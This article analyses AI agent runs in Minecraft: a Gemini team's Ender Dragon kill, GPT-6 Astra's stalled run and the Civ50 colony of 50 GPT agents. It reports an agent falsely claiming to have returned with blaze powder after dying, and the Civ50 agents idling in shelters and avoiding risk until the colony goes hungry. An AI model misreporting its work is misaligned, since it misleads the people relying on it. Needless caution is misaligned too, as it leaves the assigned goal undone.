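The team needed Eyes of Ender, which players make from ender pearls and blaze powder, to find and open the End portal. The pearls come from Endermen, tall monsters that teleport towards anyone who looks at them. The agents built shelters with ceilings two blocks high, too low for Endermen to enter, and killed them from inside.

Blaze powder comes from monsters that guard fortresses in the Nether, and getting it home took more than six hours. Janesick burned to death with twelve pieces, and a fireball destroyed another pile of dropped items. One second after burning to death, janesick reported coming back with the powder. Gyldenia noticed the contradiction within three minutes.

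An Eye of Ender flies towards the nearest stronghold when a player throws it, so the stronghold should lie somewhere along its path. Janesick threw two eyes from different places and wrote a program that recorded each eye's position every 50 milliseconds. If the throws start at *P<sub>1</sub>* and *P<sub>2</sub>* and go in directions *u<sub>1</sub>* and *u<sub>2</sub>*, their paths cross where

P<sub>1</sub> + t<sub>1</sub>u<sub>1</sub> = P<sub>2</sub> + t<sub>2</sub>u<sub>2</sub>.

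The east–west and north–south coordinates each give an equation, enough to solve for the two unknown distances, *t<sub>1</sub>* and *t<sub>2</sub>*. The first throw started at (17.5, −164.5) and went in the direction (0.324, −0.946). The paths crossed about 1,280 blocks along that line, at (432, −1376). The portal room was at (463, −1406), 43 blocks from the estimate. Human players use the same method, but they usually have to read the direction off the screen.

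The team nearly lost the eyes on the way there. Auratian drowned while carrying all twelve, and items that a player drops on death disappear after a few minutes. Janesick and auratian sent bulicame the location and the deadline, and bulicame picked them all up with two and a half minutes left.

### Fourteen hours with the dragon

The agents reached the End in less than half the total time, then needed nearly 14 hours to finish. The dragon killed them 69 times. Between attempts, they used Mineflayer to read the dragon's internal state, including a number that indicated what it was doing, and wrote down rules such as approaching only while it was perched. When the dragon got stuck, all four agents jumped into the void and died, which sent them back to their beds. This left the End empty, so the game unloaded that dimension and reset the dragon.

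None of this could have worked for long, because ten crystals on tall obsidian pillars kept restoring the dragon to full health. Auratian pointed this out about 21 hours into the run. It also found a way to destroy the crystals without a pickaxe, by stacking dirt next to each pillar, punching the crystal and digging back down by hand. The team took four hours and 40 minutes to destroy all ten. The dragon died 39 minutes later, when bulicame had 2.5 of its 20 health points left.

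The healing crystals are among the best-known features of this fight, and Faldor and colleagues say that Gemini 4 Argon knows a great deal about Minecraft from its training. The model had very probably come across the fact that the crystals heal the dragon many times, yet the team fought for hours before acting on it. The clear goal didn't prevent this mistake, but it made the lack of progress visible, because the agents could read the dragon's health as a number and see it return to full.

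### How much help the agents had

The agents played on Easy difficulty, where monsters do less damage than on Normal and hunger can't kill a player. As usual with Mineflayer, they also had access to hidden blocks, and its path-finding add-on planned their routes. Even so, they died 605 times, or once every 11 minutes per player, and 22% of their programs ended in an error. They lost time and sometimes equipment when they died, but the objective didn't penalise deaths.

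Faldor and colleagues compare the agents' 27 hours with a median of 45 hours for people who finish the game's main story. The comparison makes the agents look faster than they were, because four of them played at once, for a total of 109 player-hours. The fastest human in a random world needed less than seven minutes. At the model's standard price, the run up to the dragon's death would have cost about $1,040, or half that at the introductory price.

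This was a single run and the team's first attempt, so we don't know how often such a team would succeed. The server also restarted six times and resumed from saved copies of the world.

Faldor and colleagues call the Ender Dragon run the first autonomous completion of Minecraft by AI agents that used only the standard library, without human-written game tools or a world chosen in advance. They cite two other recent dragon kills that did not meet all of these conditions. In a run dated 15 September 2026, AI Bengineering had a single Claude Opus 5 agent kill the dragon on Normal difficulty. The agent could call 37 high-level Minecraft tools written by people. Malde's project used one model to plan and another to select actions, in a world known to suit fast runs. It played on Peaceful difficulty, which removes most of the danger from monsters.

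The Claude run shows that a single agent can kill the dragon, though Claude's tools may have handled some of the work that the Gemini agents had to program themselves. None of the three runs shows that a model can finish the game from the screen alone.

### GPT-6 Astra and the creeper

Vals AI, a company that tests AI models, had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Minecraft for 141 hours through ordinary computer control. The model therefore had to work from the screen, as SIMA 2 did, instead of calling Mineflayer. According to *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* (Tom's Hardware, 16 September 2026), the model got further in the test than any other AI system had.

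Astra had collected valuable equipment for the last part of the game and put it in a chest. A creeper, a monster that explodes near players, then blew up the chest and Astra's bed. The equipment was gone, and without the bed Astra would return to the world's original starting point whenever it died. According to Vals AI's record, Astra discovered the loss only later, and "it all went downhill from here". Astra then spent several hours just farming potatoes.

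Tom's Hardware describes this as a lapse in motivation and says the explosion effectively reset Astra's progress to zero. But the world still contained whatever Astra had built or dug elsewhere. Growing food is a sensible start for a player with no equipment, but Astra kept farming for hours. The article doesn't establish why. Astra may have had no good plan for recovering, or it may have lost track of its goal.

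The interface could explain part of the difference from the Gemini run. A Mineflayer program can detect a creeper behind the player, which an agent watching the screen can't see. The Gemini agents also had teammates who could rescue lost items, while Astra had put the items it needed most in one place. Since the runs also used different models, we can't tell which difference mattered most.

When the article appeared, Vals AI's statement that Astra had got further in Minecraft than any AI system ever had could have been true only among agents without such tools. The Claude Opus 5 agent had killed the dragon the day before.

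### Fifty agents build a civilization

The same autumn, the startup investor Y Combinator worked on an experiment called Civ50 with Olam Labs, which makes environments for testing groups of agents. According to Y Combinator's *Agents in Games* (2026), 50 agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol had three hours in a survival world and one goal: "Build a thriving civilization." They had tools based on Mineflayer, a list of all the agents, a shared computer for files and private messaging.

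Within 90 seconds, the agents had cut down almost every tree near the starting point. Ada, the first agent on the list, became the leader when others began asking it for approval. Ada wrote a plan and put it on the shared computer. The priorities were renewable food, light, a stone shelter and iron for a bucket to water the farm. The plan also included replanting trees and keeping enough animals to breed.

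This is a sensible reading of the goal. A colony needs food and shelter before it can do much else, and Ada had noticed that wood was running out. But the plan had no quick way to feed 50 players. It listed six starter wheat plants, and a harvest from them might make two loaves of bread, since each loaf takes three wheat.

Monsters killed many of the agents on the first night. An agent called Vera killed a zombie and a skeleton, turned the skeleton's bone into fertiliser and took it to the farm, where a spider killed Vera. By minute 20, the agents had died 22 times. They died only 12 more times in the remaining two hours and 40 minutes, largely because they stopped taking risks. On later nights they crowded into shelters.

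After the third night, Ada told them to "stop optional bulk excavation/building and distant scouting" and stay idle in lit shelters until they received short tasks. Another agent, Ines, kept a list of who was hungry and approved withdrawals from the food chests. Just over an hour into the run, Ines approved one cooked cod for an agent called Lorcan and told Lorcan where to collect it. According to 快科技's *50个AI代理在《我的世界》建文明* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, four agents spent 11 minutes deciding who should be in charge of fertilising a wheat field.

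Ada's order to stay still reduced the colony's need for food, because running, jumping and digging make a Minecraft player hungry sooner. But it also made the food supply harder to increase, because a colony that doesn't scout won't find animals or new places to farm.

The agents were also more cautious than the risk justified. Y Combinator points out that an agent that died came back without the items it had been carrying. In the normal game, a player also comes back with a full hunger bar, so dying would have helped a starving agent that was carrying nothing.

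Whether the agents should have accepted more deaths depends on what counts as a thriving civilization. The Gemini agents could jump into the void together because their only objective was to kill the dragon. If 50 colonists did the same to avoid preparing food, an observer might reasonably say the civilization wasn't thriving. The goal didn't specify how to weigh deaths against buildings or food, and the GPT agents chose safety.

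### Did the civilization fail?

The instruction doesn't specify a number of houses, an amount of food or a population, so the verdict depends on how a judge interprets "thriving". Y Combinator writes that a "potentially thriving civilization" became one more focused on food and survival.

News reports were blunter. Tyson (2026), in *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to 'build a thriving civilization'*, put failure in the headline and blamed "paralyzing bureaucracy". ClawBeat's *50 AI agents tried to build a thriving Minecraft civilization* (2026), a summary of a ZDNet report, also mentions the bureaucracy but describes the failure as the agents never establishing a sustainable food supply.

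Food is the better criterion. A colony that can't feed its members isn't thriving in any ordinary sense, so it seems fair to call this one a failure even without a score. A colony with enough food but only a dull row of huts would have been much harder to judge.

The evidence that bureaucracy caused the failure is weaker. The agents had cut down the trees and suffered most of their deaths before the rationing system took shape, and a food shortage is a good reason to ration. The fertiliser discussion was silly, but it lasted 11 minutes, so it used at most 44 of the four agents' 9,000 combined minutes. The 5,900 messages are a more serious sign of wasted effort. Each agent sent one every minute and a half on average, and each message took up the recipient's attention too. Without a second colony for comparison, we can't say how much more food the agents would have produced with fewer rules.

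Ada's plan suggests that the agents understood the goal well enough to start. They had more trouble carrying out the plan, and then they made it less ambitious instead of looking for a better source of food.

### Comparing the dragon team with the colony

Both groups used general-purpose models, acted through Mineflayer and shared notes. Their total playing times were also fairly close, as the table shows. The rates are calculated from totals reported by Faldor and colleagues and Y Combinator.

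| | Dragon run | Civ50 |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol |
| Agents | 4 | 50 |
| Length of the run | 27 h 14 min | 3 h |
| Total agent-hours | 109 | 150 |
| Deaths | 605 | 34 |
| Deaths per agent-hour | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Messages | 229 | About 5,900 |
| Messages per agent-hour | 2.1 | 39 |

The Gemini agents died about 24 times as often per hour as the GPT agents and still succeeded. Some of that difference comes from where they went, since the Nether and the End are much more dangerous than a farm. They also kept going back after they died, while the GPT agents mostly stayed inside. A goal with a definite end gives agents a reason to go back. The vaguer goal plausibly made it easier for the colony to settle for survival, but two runs aren't enough to establish that.

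Time alone could explain much of the contrast. Three hours into their run, the Gemini agents had diamonds and a portal to the Nether but were still a day away from killing the dragon. Under Civ50's time limit, they would have failed too. Adding agents also doesn't make crops grow faster. Fifty players in one place use up nearby trees and animals faster than four do, and they have more people to keep informed.

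Y Combinator and Olam Labs also ran contests with clear winners. In Bed Wars, a Minecraft game in which teams try to destroy each other's beds, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents played ten Claude Opus 5.5 agents. 快科技 reports that when a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks, the GPT agents diagnosed the problem and shared a workaround. Some of the Claude agents concluded that the blocks were unbreakable and gave up. In Mindustry, a game about building factories and defences, each side had 50 agents, and the GPT side won six of seven matches.

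A group of 50 GPT agents can therefore coordinate well enough to beat another group of the same size, which counts against the idea that such a group always gets stuck in discussion. The win doesn't show that the clear goal made the difference, because Mindustry has different rules from Minecraft and the GPT agents only had to do better than their opponents. A group that performed poorly could still beat a worse one.

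Y Combinator has since started a new Minecraft colony with 25 agents running GPT-6.1 Terra. If the colony does better, the improvement could come from the model or from having half as many agents to feed.

To isolate the effect of the goal, researchers could run several colonies with the same model, tools, number of agents and time limit, and change only the instruction. Some colonies would get the original sentence. Others would be told to provide a bed under a roof for every agent and a farm that produces enough food for all of them. Code could check the beds and food in every colony. If the colonies with detailed instructions did much better, the original agents probably struggled mainly with deciding what to aim for. If all the colonies went hungry, a clearer goal would not have prevented Civ50's failure.
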